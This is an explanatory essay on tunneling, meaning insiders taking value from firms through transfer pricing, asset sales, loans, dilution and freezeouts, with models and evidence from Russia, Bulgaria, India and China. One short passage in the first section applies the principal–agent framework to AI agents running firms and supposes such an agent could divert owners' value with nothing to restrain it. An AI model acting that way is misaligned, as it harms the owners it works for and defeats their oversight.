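# How controlling insiders stripped firms of nearly all their value, and what this implies for owners of AI-run firms

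## Controlling insiders, outside owners and what a near-total loss is

Tunneling is the transfer of a firm's assets, profits or ownership claims to the people who control it, on terms that harm its other owners. A manager who sells the company's warehouse to a relative at half its value is tunneling. So is a majority shareholder who makes the company buy raw materials at inflated prices from another business that the shareholder owns outright. In most stock markets, investors lose a modest part of what they hold to tunneling. In parts of the post-communist world in the 1990s, notably in Czech voucher privatization and among Russia's oil companies, insiders took nearly everything.

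A controlling insider is a manager or shareholder who decides what the firm does, regardless of what share of the profits legally belongs to them. An outside owner is anyone who has a claim on the firm's value but no control over its decisions, such as a pensioner with a hundred shares, a foreign fund with a fifth of the stock, or a government that kept a stake after selling the rest.

### Agency costs

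The conflict between controlling insiders and outside owners is one case of a more general problem. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, define an agency relationship as a contract under which one or more people (the principals) engage another person (the agent) to perform a service for them and give the agent authority over some decisions. If both sides look after their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principals.

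Principals can spend money to narrow the gap. Jensen and Meckling call this monitoring, which includes budget limits, pay schemes and operating rules as well as watching the agent. Agents can also spend money on bonding, which guarantees that they will not do certain harmful things or that they will compensate the principals if they do. Some divergence remains despite both efforts, and the money it costs the principals is the residual loss. Agency cost is the sum of monitoring, bonding and residual loss. A firm where nobody steals can therefore still have high agency costs if preventing theft is expensive.

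The residual loss arises because managers bear less of the cost of spending the firm's money on themselves as their stake falls. An owner-manager with all of the stock who spends a dollar of the firm's money on a thicker office carpet loses the full dollar. After selling 5 percent of the stock, the same person loses 95 cents, and the new shareholders lose the other five. Jensen and Meckling suspected that a larger loss comes from reduced effort, since a manager with a small stake has less reason to look for profitable new ventures.

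They also worked out who bears the cost. Suppose a founder owns all of a firm worth $100 million, sells 40 percent of it and stays on as manager. Buyers expect the firm's value to drop to $90 million because the founder will spend more on perquisites when bearing only part of their cost, so they pay 40 percent of $90 million, which is $36 million. The founder's remaining 60 percent is worth $54 million. That leaves the founder with $90 million in total, so the founder bears the whole $10 million loss at the time of the sale, before any of the extra spending takes place.

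This result is reassuring because it gives founders a reason to accept monitoring. But it holds only if buyers' guesses are right on average and the seller goes on to run the firm. The second condition fails when a state hands shares to the public, because the future insider has sold nothing and bears none of the discount.

### Separating profits from control

Cash-flow rights are the share of a firm's profits that a holder can claim. Control rights are the power to make the firm's decisions. In a single company with one vote per share, the two roughly match, so an insider with a majority of the votes also bears most of the loss from damaging the firm. *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity* (Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis, 2000) describes three ways to separate control rights from cash-flow rights.

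The most direct way to control a firm with little of its equity is to issue shares with unequal votes. Investor, the holding company of Sweden's Wallenberg group, held about 95 percent of the votes in the appliance maker Electrolux with less than 7 percent of its equity.

A pyramid gets the same result with ordinary shares. Suppose an insider owns 51 percent of company A, and company A owns 51 percent of company B. The insider picks A's board, which votes the majority of B's shares, so the insider controls B with a claim to only about 26 percent of its profits. Of every $100 B pays in dividends, A receives $51, and the insider's 51 percent share of that is about $26.

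The insider's share of the last company in a chain is the product of the stakes at each level. With exactly half at each of three levels, that share is 12.5 percent, and adding more companies can lower it further, with no minimum. In real groups, insiders often keep control with less than half at each level. The family of Li Ka-shing in Hong Kong held 35 percent of Cheung Kong, which held 44 percent of Hutchison Whampoa, so the family's share of Hutchison Whampoa was about 15 percent.

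In cross-ownership, companies in a group hold each other's shares. If an insider directly owns 10 percent of each of two companies, and each company owns 41 percent of the other, the insider controls 51 percent of the votes in both. The insider's claim on profits is about 17 percent, which is the 10 percent stake divided by the 59 percent of each company's shares that the other company does not own.

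The gap matters because of private benefits of control, meaning value that goes to whoever controls the firm and that the other owners do not share. Bebchuk and colleagues consider an insider with a fraction α of the cash-flow rights who must choose between two projects. Project Y is worth more in total. Project X is worth less but yields the insider a larger private benefit, by an amount ΔB. The insider keeps all of the private benefit and only α of everything else, and so prefers the worse project whenever

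V(Y) − V(X) < ((1 − α)/α) × ΔB

where V is a project's total value. Let the extra private benefit be 3 percent of the value of X. An insider with half of the cash-flow rights will pass up Y if it is better by less than 3 percent. At 26 percent, the stake in the pyramid above, the figure is about 8.5 percent, and at 10 percent it is 27 percent. The damage an insider is willing to do grows much faster than the stake shrinks.

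That describes the insider's incentives. Bebchuk and colleagues add that actual costs depend on what else restrains the insider, such as the law or a family's reputation. Later evidence is consistent with this. In *Separating the Impact of Dual Class Shares, Pyramids and Cross-ownership*, a study of more than 4,000 listed firms from 14 Western European countries, Bennedsen and Nielsen (2004) found that firm value was lower where control exceeded ownership, and that the effect was larger where investor protection was weaker. Part of the effect may come from the kind of firm that adopts such structures. They also found that shares with unequal votes did more harm than pyramids or cross-holdings, which the formula alone would not predict because it depends only on α.

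### Where the word came from

The name is Czech. *Чешкият глагол tunelovat и неговите деривати* (Krejčí 2023), a linguistic study written in Bulgarian, traces how the verb *tunelovat* and its derivatives took on a criminal meaning in the 1990s. A 1998 dictionary of new Czech words defines *tunelování* as financial fraud aimed at secretly draining property from a prosperous company or bank. Its example for *tunelář*, the person who does this, describes a firm that had a clear and promising future until the *tuneláři* noticed it. A later Czech–Bulgarian dictionary of colloquial speech defines the verb as dishonestly driving a firm into bankruptcy while enriching oneself.

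Economists borrowed the word "tunnelling" and broadened its meaning. Johnson, La Porta and colleagues (2000), in *Tunnelling*, use it for any transfer of assets and profits out of a firm to benefit the people who control it. The transfer need not be secret, criminal or ruinous to the firm. The insider may move resources out through self-dealing, meaning transactions in which he is on both sides. He may also leave the assets in place and increase his share of the firm, for instance by having it issue new shares to him cheaply.

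Johnson and colleagues' definition of tunneling also explicitly excludes incompetent management, jobs for relatives, investing too much or too little, and resisting takeovers that would raise the firm's value. All of these are agency costs. A manager who builds a useless factory is therefore not tunneling, even though he may destroy as much value as one who tunnels by stealing a good factory.

They used "tunneling" to describe what a controlling shareholder does, who is typically also a top manager. The term soon came to cover managers whether or not they controlled the firm's shares. In *Privatization and Corporate Governance*, Johnson and Shleifer (2004) describe privatized firms whose own managers tunneled them, sometimes together with the managers of the investment funds that held the shares.

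Much tunneling in the economists' sense is legal. In a Belgian case that Johnson and colleagues recount, minority shareholders of a company called Barro complained that its French parent, Flambo, had withdrawn a substantial sum from Barro's accounts and not repaid it, diverted an important contract to itself, and forced Barro to buy all the new shares in a Flambo capital increase. The court did not object in principle to a subsidiary supporting its parent, as long as the subsidiary was in no danger of bankruptcy. It made further transfers subject to judicial review but ordered no remedy for the earlier ones.

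The court in this case let the parent take a good deal from the company but not ruin it, which is far less than the Czech dictionary's meaning. A handful of textbook cases cannot show how common such rulings were.

### Three yardsticks for a loss

An owner's loss of 60 or 95 percent has to be measured from a starting value. There are at least three possible ones: the share price before the insider took control, the value the firm would have had under honest management, and the value of comparable firms abroad. These can differ greatly.

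In an invented example, the stock market values all of a cement company's shares at $100 million before an insider gains control. The company would be worth $250 million if it were run honestly in the same country and under the same taxes. A company with similar kilns and output in a rich country trades at $1 billion. After gaining control, the insider transfers the export contracts and the best quarry to a private company he owns, leaving the cement company worth $40 million.

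| Yardstick | Starting value | Value left | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share price before the insider took control | $100 million | $40 million | 60% |
| Value under honest management | $250 million | $40 million | 84% |
| Comparable firm abroad | $1 billion | $40 million | 96% |

The pre-takeover price is the easiest to look up, and it usually understates the loss. As Jensen and Meckling's argument implies, buyers take expected theft off the price in advance. A price of $100 million is what investors would pay, leaving aside any extra discount for risk, if they saw five chances in seven that the company would end up at $40 million and two in seven that it would reach $250 million. Someone who bought at that price really has lost 60 percent of the money put in, so the figure is not wrong. It leaves out the $150 million that the prospect of theft had already taken off the price. (Forged accounts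 can push the error the other way, by raising the price above anything the firm was worth.)

Comparing a firm with similar firms abroad tends to overstate the loss caused by insiders, because it attributes the whole gap in value to them. A cement company in a poor country is also worth less because of price controls, bad roads, old equipment and the risk that the next government will confiscate it. Some of the gap may well be due to theft or fear of theft, but the comparison doesn't show how much.

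Owners' losses to insiders should be measured against what the firm would have been worth under honest management, which nobody can observe. Even the fair price of a single block of shares can be hard to settle. Johnson and colleagues describe how Volkswagen, which held 75 percent of Audi, bought out a small Audi shareholder at 145 marks a share, based on its own valuation. Two weeks later it paid a bank 220 marks a share for a 14 percent stake. The small shareholder lost about a third if the bank's price is the benchmark, but nothing if Volkswagen's valuation is. The bank's price may also have included a premium for the size of the stake.

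A near-total loss means that outside owners lose roughly 90 percent or more of what their claim would have been worth under honest management. The outside owners of the invented cement company lose 84 percent, which falls short of that threshold, although a journalist comparing the company with its foreign counterpart could accurately report a 96 percent loss.

The definition refers to the owners' claim because the firm itself may be unharmed. Suppose the insider leaves the quarry and the contracts alone, but has the company issue nine new shares for every existing one and sell them all to him for almost nothing. The company is still worth $250 million, but the old shares now represent a tenth of the company, so their holders have lost 90 percent of their investment's value.

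### From a fraction to nearly all

In Jensen and Meckling's main model, the manager stops short of taking the whole firm because each further perquisite is worth less to him than the one before. This result assumes that he cannot turn what he takes into spendable wealth at a constant rate. In a footnote, they set aside the case of a manager who can steal cash, for whom the relevant limit would be the "fence commission", the cut that a dealer in stolen goods keeps.

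A manager who owns 26 percent of the firm and pays a commission of 30 cents on each stolen dollar receives 70 cents and loses 26 cents through the stake. The net gain of 44 cents is the same for every dollar, so the manager has no financial reason to stop before everything is gone. Yet agency costs are usually only a fraction of firm value, so something outside this calculation must ordinarily restrain insiders. The question is what was missing where losses were nearly total.

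The same question arises for owners of AI-run firms, where AI agents make ordinary business decisions on behalf of human owners. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) already treat delegation to such agents as a principal–agent problem in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, and it closely fits Jensen and Meckling's definition. The formula of Bebchuk and colleagues is less straightforward to apply. An AI agent holds no shares, so α is zero, and as α approaches zero, the loss an insider will accept for any given private benefit grows without limit. But the formula also requires a private benefit, and it is not obvious what that would be for an agent that does not consume what it takes.

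## The ways value is taken out of a firm

Insiders take private benefits through different kinds of transactions, which leave different traces in the firm's books. Atanasov, Black and Ciccotello (2014), in *Unbundling and Measuring Tunneling*, sort these transactions into three types, comparing the firm to a grove of apple trees. In cash-flow tunneling, insiders take part of this year's apples. In asset tunneling, they take some of the trees or make the firm overpay for new ones. In equity tunneling, they take claims to own the grove, leaving the apples and trees in place.

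### Cash flow: cheap sales and inflated purchases

Transfer pricing shifts profit from the firm to an insider's company through the prices at which the two trade. On the sales side, the insider sets up a trading company, has the firm sell its output to that company below the market price, and resells the goods at full price. The sales in the firm's accounts are genuine and its balance sheet looks normal, but its revenue and margin are lower than a competitor would report.

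Outsiders can detect underpriced sales most easily when the product has a public price, because they can divide revenue by the quantity sold and compare the result with that price. Atanasov and colleagues cite the Russian oil company Yukos, which reported revenue of $8.60 a barrel for 1996, about $4 less than world prices implied.

An insider can take value out of a firm by having it overpay the insider's own company for goods or services. Overpriced raw materials reduce the gross margin, which is what remains of sales after the direct cost of the goods. Overpriced management services and excessive salaries count as overheads, so they reduce the operating margin but not the gross margin.

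It is harder to prove that a firm overpaid an insider for a product when nobody else sells it. In 1986 Coca-Cola sold 51 percent of its bottling subsidiary, Coca-Cola Enterprises, to the public. In 1993 the bottler bought $1.2 billion of syrup from Coca-Cola, 40 percent of the bottler's cost of goods sold. Coke syrup has no market price, so an outsider can only compare the bottler's margins with those of similar companies and with its own margins before the share sale. Atanasov and colleagues found little evidence that Coca-Cola overcharged for syrup.

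### Assets: cheap sales, overpriced purchases and loans

An insider who has the firm sell him a factory at half its value takes all of the factory's future profits in one transaction. With transfer pricing, the firm could recover if the insider stopped next year. The accounts record the sale at the agreed price, so the firm may even report a gain if the factory was on the books at an old, low cost.

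Return on assets (profit divided by the book value of assets) won't necessarily reveal the loss of an asset, because profit and assets shrink together. It falls only if the remaining assets were more productive alongside the missing one, as when a gas field loses its pipeline. Outsiders therefore need to know who bought the asset and what it was worth. Intangible assets are even harder to trace. *Law and Tunneling* (Atanasov, Black and Ciccotello, 2011) lists examples such as trade secrets and business opportunities, which often never appeared on the balance sheet.

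Insiders can also sell their own assets to the firm at inflated prices. Accountants generally assume the firm paid a fair price and record any excess over the asset's apparent value as goodwill. Total assets therefore look intact while profits fall, so return on assets drops sharply. Atanasov and colleagues think this happened at Coca-Cola Enterprises, which apparently borrowed money to overpay its parent for bottling plants. The inflated plant values then raised its depreciation charges for years. Shareholders sued, but the court dismissed the case on procedural grounds.

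Loans to insiders' companies span more than one family. A low interest rate takes cash flow from the firm, and a large loan deprives it of money it may need for investment. The insider can also decline to repay in bad times, which gives him a larger share of the firm's reduced value. Bernard Ebbers, who ran the American telecom company WorldCom, borrowed $415 million from it during its decline.

A loan to an insider is hard to spot because the firm's balance sheet shows an equal sum owed to it in place of the cash. Total assets don't change until someone admits that the borrower won't pay. A guarantee is even harder to spot, because no money leaves the firm when it promises a bank that it will repay an insider's loan, and the promise may appear only in a note to the accounts. One warning sign is a large sum placed with related companies that earns almost nothing. At Kalyani Steels in India,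 stakes in sister companies made up over two-thirds of net worth but returned less than 1 percent, according to *Ferreting Out Tunneling* (Bertrand, Mehta and Mullainathan, 2002).

### Dilution

Equity tunneling doesn't directly change the firm's sales, costs or productive assets, so outsiders have to watch the number of shares and who buys them. In dilution, the firm issues new shares to insiders at a low price, as in the cement company's nine-for-one issue.

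The loss follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose each old share is worth V, and the firm issues i new shares for every old one at a discount d, so that the price of a new share is V(1 − d). For each old share, the firm is now worth V plus the new money, iV(1 − d), and 1 + i shares divide that sum. Each share is therefore worth

V × [1 − d × i/(1 + i)]

Outsiders who buy no new shares lose d × i/(1 + i) of their investment's value. If they buy a fraction p of the new shares they would need to keep their percentage of the firm, they recover the same fraction of the loss. This gives the formula in *How Does Law Affect Finance?* (Atanasov, Black and colleagues, 2010), a study of Bulgarian firms:

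loss to outsiders = d(1 − p) × i/(1 + i)

The discount is measured from what a share would be worth if nobody expected dilution or a freezeout. The market price is usually lower than that, so selling new shares to insiders at the market price can still dilute outsiders.

Suppose insiders buy every new share at 1 percent of its value, so that d = 0.99 and p = 0. With 1.94 new shares for each old one, a ratio from share issues in the Yukos group, the loss is 0.99 × 1.94/2.94, or about 65 percent. With 2.43 new shares, also from Yukos, it is about 70 percent. A 90 percent loss by dilution alone would take ten new shares for each old one.

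A contract to sell output below the market price can take most of the firm's remaining value. Suppose the diluted firm produces oil for $7 a barrel when the market price is $12, and the insider has it sell all its oil to his trading company for $8. The price is a third lower, but profit falls by 80 percent, from $5 a barrel to $1, because costs stay the same. If investors expect the contract to last, the shares lose 80 percent of their remaining value.

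| New shares per old share | Value left after dilution | Value left after the oil contract | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.94 | 35% | 7% | 93% |
| 2.43 | 30% | 6% | 94% |

Neither the dilution nor the contract would cause a near-total loss alone. The insider gains less from the contract than he would have before the dilution, because he now owns more of the firm and so bears more of its lost profit. He may still want the contract, since money in his own trading company is harder for the firm's creditors to reach, and he could keep that money even if a court cancelled the new shares.

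The assumption that outsiders buy nothing can be nearly right even where shareholders have a right to buy their portion of a new issue, as they do in many legal systems. Bulgarian shareholders had that right before the country's 2002 reform, but Atanasov and colleagues estimate that p was close to zero in large share issues by listed firms. Notice periods were short, and the authorities often failed to enforce the notice rules. Shareholders also had reason not to buy if they expected the insider to force them out later at an even lower price.

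Atanasov and colleagues counted 128 of these pre-reform issues that raised the number of shares by at least 20 percent, and 109 of them more than doubled it. The median increase was 177 percent, not far below the smaller Yukos figure. The researchers had no offer prices for most of the issues, so they couldn't calculate the typical loss.

One exception is Sofarma, among the most liquid companies on the Bulgarian exchange. Its shares traded at about 13 lev in December 2000, when it announced an issue of new shares at 1 lev each that increased the number of shares by 536 percent. Outsiders bought about two-thirds of the new shares offered to them. With the market price as the measure of value, the formula puts their loss at about 26 percent. They would have lost about 78 percent if they had bought nothing.

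### Freezeouts

In a freezeout, the controlling insider forces the remaining outsiders to sell their shares. Outsiders can see the offer price, but they need an estimate of the firm's true value to know how much they are losing. The market price can be a very poor guide to that value. If fear of tunneling has already cut the market price to half the true value, an insider who pays a 10 percent premium over the market price gets the shares for 55 percent of what they are worth.

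Before the reform, Bulgarian law set the minimum offer at the average market price over the previous three months. Insiders could lower that average by diluting the shares first, or by trading with related parties at low prices. If the shares hadn't traded during those three months, the insider could remove the company from the exchange without making any offer, a step known as "going dark". Of the 492 delisted firms in the 2010 study, 386 left this way. Afterwards the company no longer had to give shareholders financial statements, so they had little chance of detecting further tunneling.

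In an earlier version of the study, Atanasov, Ciccotello and Gyoshev (2005) estimated that formal freezeout offers averaged about 25 percent of the shares' intrinsic value. That average excludes companies that went dark, where the effective price was often close to zero.

### Reading the ratios

Outsiders who can't see individual transactions can compare a firm's financial ratios with those of its competitors. Return on assets reflects what insiders have already taken from profits. The price-earnings ratio, which is the share price divided by profit per share, also reflects what investors expect insiders to take in the future. The model in *Unbundling and Measuring Tunneling* implies the following patterns.

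| Type of tunneling | Return on assets | Price-earnings ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Steady diversion of cash flow | Low | Normal |
| Overpriced assets already bought | Very low | Little changed |
| Expected asset tunneling | Normal | Low |
| Expected dilution or freezeout | Normal | Low |

When insiders steadily divert cash flow, the price-earnings ratio does not change, because the share price and reported profit fall by the same proportion. A low return on assets or a low price-earnings ratio is only a clue that insiders are taking value, since bad management can also lower the return on assets and poor growth prospects can lower the price-earnings ratio.

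In the model, moderate threats can also add up to a large loss. Suppose an insider diverts a quarter of a firm's profit. Investors see a 50 percent chance that he will steal half of the firm's assets, which would make the rest 10 percent less productive, and a separate 50 percent chance that he will halve the outsiders' stake by dilution. The shares then trade at 40 percent of their value without tunneling, even though the insider has so far taken only a quarter of the profit.

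Insiders at Gazprom, Russia's gas company, combined three ways of taking value out of the firm. They sold gas cheaply to intermediaries they controlled, sold gas fields and pipelines to related parties at low prices, and acquired Gazprom shares cheaply.

### Evidence from India and China

Individual cases don't show how much tunneling is normal. Bertrand and two colleagues tried to measure it in Indian business groups, where one family typically controls several separate companies. Groups included 28 percent of Indian firms but held 73 percent of the assets, according to their slides, *A Comparison of Group and Non-Group Firms in India*.

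One test for tunneling uses industry-wide changes in profit. If all the other steelmakers suddenly earn more on their assets, a given steelmaker should earn more too, and the size of its assets predicts how much. If a family is tunneling, part of that gain should disappear from companies where it has few cash-flow rights and appear in companies where it has many.

Bertrand and colleagues applied this test to about 18,600 annual observations from 1989 to 1999. For each extra rupee of predicted profit, independent firms reported 1.05 rupees and group firms about 0.30 rupee less. Within groups, the shortfall was smaller in firms where directors owned more of the shares, which the study used as a proxy for the family's stake. Profits elsewhere in the group rose by enough to account for roughly 60 percent of the missing money. Mutual insurance among group firms could explain some of this, but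 not why the money flowed mainly towards firms in which the family had larger stakes.

The gap appeared in nonoperating items, such as interest and write-offs, and not in operating profit. Transfer pricing would have reduced operating profit, so it was probably not the main way value was taken out.

Siegel and Choudhury (2012), in *A Reexamination of Tunneling and Business Groups*, dispute the finding. They point out that the database at the time left out companies that had later failed, and that many firms could choose whether to disclose insiders' stakes. The original analysis also treated repeated observations of the same firm as independent. When they corrected this and used a fuller sample, the difference between group firms and independent firms was no longer statistically significant.

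They also give an innocent explanation for any remaining difference. Group firms did more manufacturing, while independent firms more often resold finished goods. When demand jumps, a manufacturer has to spend more on electricity and repairs, so less of the extra revenue becomes profit.

They illustrate this by comparing two coal companies. In 2004 the independent firm, Gujarat NRE Coke, had a profit margin of 47 percent, against 4 percent for Himadri Chemicals, which belonged to a group. Himadri made a wider range of products and spent about 7 percent of its revenue on energy, while Gujarat spent almost nothing on it. But the 7-point difference in energy costs can't explain the 43-point difference in margins, so the example is weaker than their statistical evidence.

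Siegel and Choudhury accept that a minority of Indian firms expropriated their investors. They also report that Dharmapala and Khanna, who studied reforms after 1999, found no significant group effect either, but attributed this to the later period. The criticisms of the data and the statistics are serious enough that the 0.30 rupee figure is not a reliable estimate of average tunneling. Even if it were right, insiders would have taken less than a third of each additional rupee of profit, which is far less than nearly all of it.

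Jiang, Lee and Yue (2010), in *Tunneling through intercorporate loans*, examined a single route in China, the loans through which controlling shareholders took billions of renminbi from hundreds of listed companies between 1996 and 2006. They documented the loans directly, whereas Bertrand and colleagues had to infer tunneling from missing profits. The totals show that the practice was widespread, but not what fraction of a typical company's value it took.

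Share prices suggest that investors later saw such lending as bad for the lender. In *Who gains from credit granted between firms?*, He, Lu and Ongena studied 719 announcements of loans between Chinese companies from 2005 to 2012. On average, the lender's shares did worse than expected and the borrower's did better. That fits tunneling, but investors may also have taken the loan as a sign that the lender had run out of good projects.

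### Why courts allow much of it

Many of these transactions are legal, even in countries with effective courts. Johnson and colleagues explain this through two duties that appear in all major legal systems. The duty of care requires directors to act as a reasonable person would, and courts usually give them the benefit of the doubt on business decisions. The duty of loyalty forbids insiders to profit at the owners' expense. If a court treats a self-dealing transaction as a question of care, the outsiders have to show that it had no legitimate purpose, whereas under the duty of loyalty the insider may have to show that the terms were fair.

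In a French case, the Peronnet family controlled SARL Peronnet and set up a second company that only family members owned. The second company borrowed money, built a warehouse, leased it to SARL Peronnet and used the rent to repay the loan. SAICO, a minority shareholder, argued that the family had taken an opportunity that belonged to SARL Peronnet. The court ruled for the family because SARL Peronnet's sales had grown, SAICO had shared in the benefit, and the arrangement had a legitimate business purpose. It did not examine whether the rent was fair.

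In an Italian case about transfer pricing, the Swiss machinery maker Sarcem owned 51 percent of its Italian counterpart, Marcilli. The two shareholders who owned the other 49 percent complained that Sarcem made Marcilli export only through Sarcem, added too large a markup and paid late. They couldn't seek damages without Sarcem's consent, so they asked for a judicial investigation. The court refused, finding that Sarcem's conduct was consistent with a policy for the whole group. Italy's conflict-of-interest rules covered formal decisions by boards and shareholder meetings, so they didn't apply to the day-to-day trade the shareholders complained about.

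In the Barro case, a Belgian court also relied on the interest of the group. It let a French parent draw on its subsidiary as long as the subsidiary was in no danger of bankruptcy. Belgium had no statute on dealings between companies in the same group. In all three cases, the insider had a plausible business reason, and the court didn't ask whether the outsiders had received a fair price.

Johnson and colleagues connect this to civil law, the tradition of most of continental Europe, in which judges rely mainly on written statutes. Statutes make the law predictable, but insiders can design an unfair transaction that complies with them. Judges in common law countries such as Britain and the United States have more freedom to apply a general standard of fairness. Johnson and colleagues think such judges would have been very suspicious of the Peronnet warehouse unless the family could show an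 independent valuation or approval by independent directors.

The contrast is weaker in practice. According to *Law and Tunneling*, American law usually accepts a transaction with an insider if directors with no stake in it have approved it. Atanasov and colleagues knew of no successful challenge to the fairness of an ordinary cash-flow transaction that had gone through the proper process.

Insiders can also take a large part of the outsiders' investment through a transaction that satisfies a price rule. Before 2002, Bulgarian firms could not legally sell new shares below face value, typically 1 lev. Sofarma offered shares at a thirteenth of their market price and still met that requirement.

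## When an insider gains more by taking everything than by building the firm

Even where courts allow it, taking value out of a firm costs the insider something. He may have to set up a trading company, pay lawyers and risk a lawsuit. How much he takes depends on how quickly these costs grow as he takes more.

### The diversion model

La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and colleagues (2002), in *Investor Protection and Corporate Valuation*, model an insider who holds a fraction α of the cash-flow rights and makes every decision. He diverts a fraction s of the profits to himself and pays out the rest as dividends, of which he receives α. Diversion wastes some of the money, and he bears the waste. In the simplest version the waste is c × s²/2, where c is higher if the law protects outside owners better. The insider ends up with this share of the profits:

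α(1 − s) + s − c × s²/2

Each extra dollar he diverts costs him α in lost dividends and c × s in waste. He keeps going until the two add up to a dollar, which gives

s = (1 − α)/c

If the formula gives more than 1, he takes everything.

When c is 2, an insider who owns half of the firm takes 25 percent of the profits. He stops there because taking another dollar would cost him 50 cents in waste and 50 cents in lost dividends. An insider who owns 10 percent of the firm takes 45 percent. The stake matters less where the law is stricter. When c is 4, the same two insiders take 12.5 and 22.5 percent.

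La Porta and colleagues tested the model's predictions on 539 large firms in 27 wealthy economies, each with a shareholder who controlled more than 10 percent of the votes. Firms were worth more relative to their assets in countries with better investor protection, and when their controlling shareholder held more of the cash-flow rights. The measures of protection were rough; one was whether a country's company law came from the common law tradition. Since the sample covers the largest firms in rich countries, it provides evidence only about moderate losses.

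### Why total taking is a special case

A smaller stake alone cannot turn a moderate loss into a near-total one. When c is 2, even an insider with no stake takes only 50 percent. An insider takes everything only if c is at most 1 − α, which is 0.5 for one who owns half the firm and 0.9 for one who owns a tenth.

| c | Taken by an insider with 50% | Taken by an insider with 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 45% |
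| 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 100% | 100% |

Economists call the result in the last two rows a corner solution, because the insider's best choice is at the limit of what is possible. When losses are moderate, he stops where taking another dollar would cost him as much as he gains. At a corner solution, he would still gain by taking more, and he stops only because nothing is left. Small improvements in the law or in his incentives then have no effect. If c is 0.25, raising his stake from 10 to 50 percent saves the outside owners nothing.

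A loss of 90 percent can also occur just short of total extraction, as the table shows for c at 1, though the range of c that produces such a near-total loss is narrow. An insider who owns a tenth of the firm takes between 90 and 100 percent of its value when c is between 0.9 and 1, and takes everything when c is lower.

The steady rise in waste is an assumption. If waste were a flat share of every dollar, like the fence's commission, the insider would take either nothing or everything. Atanasov and colleagues point out that models of this kind need a rising cost to produce a partial loss, and that this cost has no direct connection to what the law forbids. With dilution, for example, a firm that issues ten new shares for every old one needs much the same paperwork as a firm that issues one, so without legal limits the insider has little reason to stop early.

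La Porta and colleagues drew on an earlier model from Burkart, Gromb and Panunzi's *Why Higher Takeover Premia Protect Minority Shareholders* (1998), which assumes that the last bit of diversion yields the insider nothing. In this model, an insider with any stake in the firm therefore never takes everything. The simplification is reasonable for studying takeovers in countries with working courts, but it rules out near-total loss.

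*Takeovers under Asymmetric Information* (Stepanov 2012) makes the opposite simplification. It assumes that the law caps the fraction an insider can divert, and that diverting up to the cap costs him nothing. He therefore diverts the maximum unless he owns the whole firm. If the cap is near 100 percent, outside owners lose nearly everything. Which version is closer to reality probably depends on the transaction. Overpriced purchases become harder to hide as they grow, while a rule on share issues either blocks the insider or leaves him free to proceed.

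In the diversion model, when c is 2, an insider whose stake is cut from 50 to 10 percent takes less than twice as much. The stake matters far more in the project-choice formula of Bebchuk and colleagues, which has no rising cost to restrain him.

Even in Russia, routine diversion at large companies was far from total by the early 2000s. Gómez and Mironov, in *Income Diversion, Corporate Governance and Firm Value*, used leaked central bank records to trace payments from 156 large Russian companies to shell firms between 1999 and 2004. The companies used the shells to inflate their costs. The shells were typically registered to homeless people or people who had lost their identity papers. The average company diverted about 1.8 percent of its revenue a year this way, which is 18 percent of profit if true profit is a tenth of revenue. The estimate leaves out underpriced sales, asset transfers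 and dilution, so insiders may have taken considerably more in total.

### The controller's dilemma

The model covers a single period, so the insider loses nothing by leaving a ruined firm behind. *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance* (Black, Kraakman and Tarassova, 2000) describes a longer-term choice, which it calls the controller's dilemma. An insider can build up the firm and share the gains with the outside owners, or take what is there now. If he takes it, investors stop paying for new equipment, suppliers refuse credit and the best workers leave.

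Suppose a firm earns $100 a year and the insider owns 40 percent, so honest management brings him $40 a year. He could instead take $300 by stripping the firm, leaving it worthless. If he discounts future money at 10 percent a year, the $40 a year is worth $400 to him, and he keeps the firm going. At 20 percent it is worth only $200, so he strips the firm. A patient insider may also strip the firm if he thinks he could lose control of it. If he discounts at 10 percent but faces a one in ten chance each year that someone seizes the firm before it pays the dividend, honest management is worth only $180 to him.

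Other people's fears can also change his choice. If suppliers expect him to strip the firm, they may demand cash in advance. Suppose this cuts profit to $60 a year. At a discount rate of 10 percent, his share is now worth $240, while the buildings and machinery would still bring him $300. The suppliers' precautions have made stripping the firm more profitable for him than running it.

Some evidence suggests that diversion harms the firm itself. In *Taxes, Theft, and Firm Performance*, Mironov (2013) measured payments to shell firms by 45,429 Russian companies and found that companies that diverted more performed worse. He attributes this mainly to managers enriching themselves rather than to tax evasion itself. Insiders have more reason to strip a failing firm, so poor performance could also cause diversion. But Gómez and Mironov note that private firms in the 2013 study diverted more after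 good news such as rising revenue, which makes this explanation less likely.

### Seven factors that tip the choice

Black and colleagues list seven factors that affect what the insider does: the firm's profitability, the business climate, the split between control and cash-flow rights, his time horizon, the capital markets, his skill and his morals.

An insider gives up little by stripping a firm that makes no profit. In one example, an unprofitable firm is worth $1,000 broken up and $1,500 sold whole. An insider with 40 percent would receive $600 from an honest sale, but $1,000 if he could break up the firm and keep all the proceeds. The honest sale would pay him more only if he owned more than two-thirds of the firm. Breaking it up destroys $500 of value, and the outside owners lose the $900 they would have received.

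In principle the outside owners could pay him to sell the firm whole. If they gave him $450 of their $900, he would have $1,050 and they would keep $450 instead of nothing. But thousands of small shareholders can't easily organise such a payment, and each would prefer the others to pay. They would also need a court that could stop him from taking the money and stripping the firm anyway, and such a court could probably stop the stripping without any payment.

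A wide split between control and cash-flow rights makes an insider reluctant to sell assets even at a good price. In an example from Bebchuk and colleagues, all shareholders receive the proceeds of a sale in proportion to their stakes. If private benefits make up 5 percent of an asset's total value, an insider who owns half of the firm will refuse any offer below 105 percent of that value, and one who owns a tenth will refuse any offer below 145 percent.

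The business climate includes taxes, corruption and anything else that reduces the profits of an honestly run firm. In the diversion model, if c is 2 and the insider owns half of the firm, a 30 percent tax on reported profit cuts his share of each reported dollar from 50 cents to 35. If the tax office never sees the diverted money, diversion rises from 25 to 32.5 percent. *Theft and Taxes* (Desai, Dyck and Zingales, 2007) also finds that higher tax rates increase diversion. Stricter tax enforcement, it finds, reduces diversion and can raise a firm's stock market value even though the firm pays more tax. Enforcement can help shareholders because a tax inspector looking for hidden profit is in effect also looking for money hidden from them.

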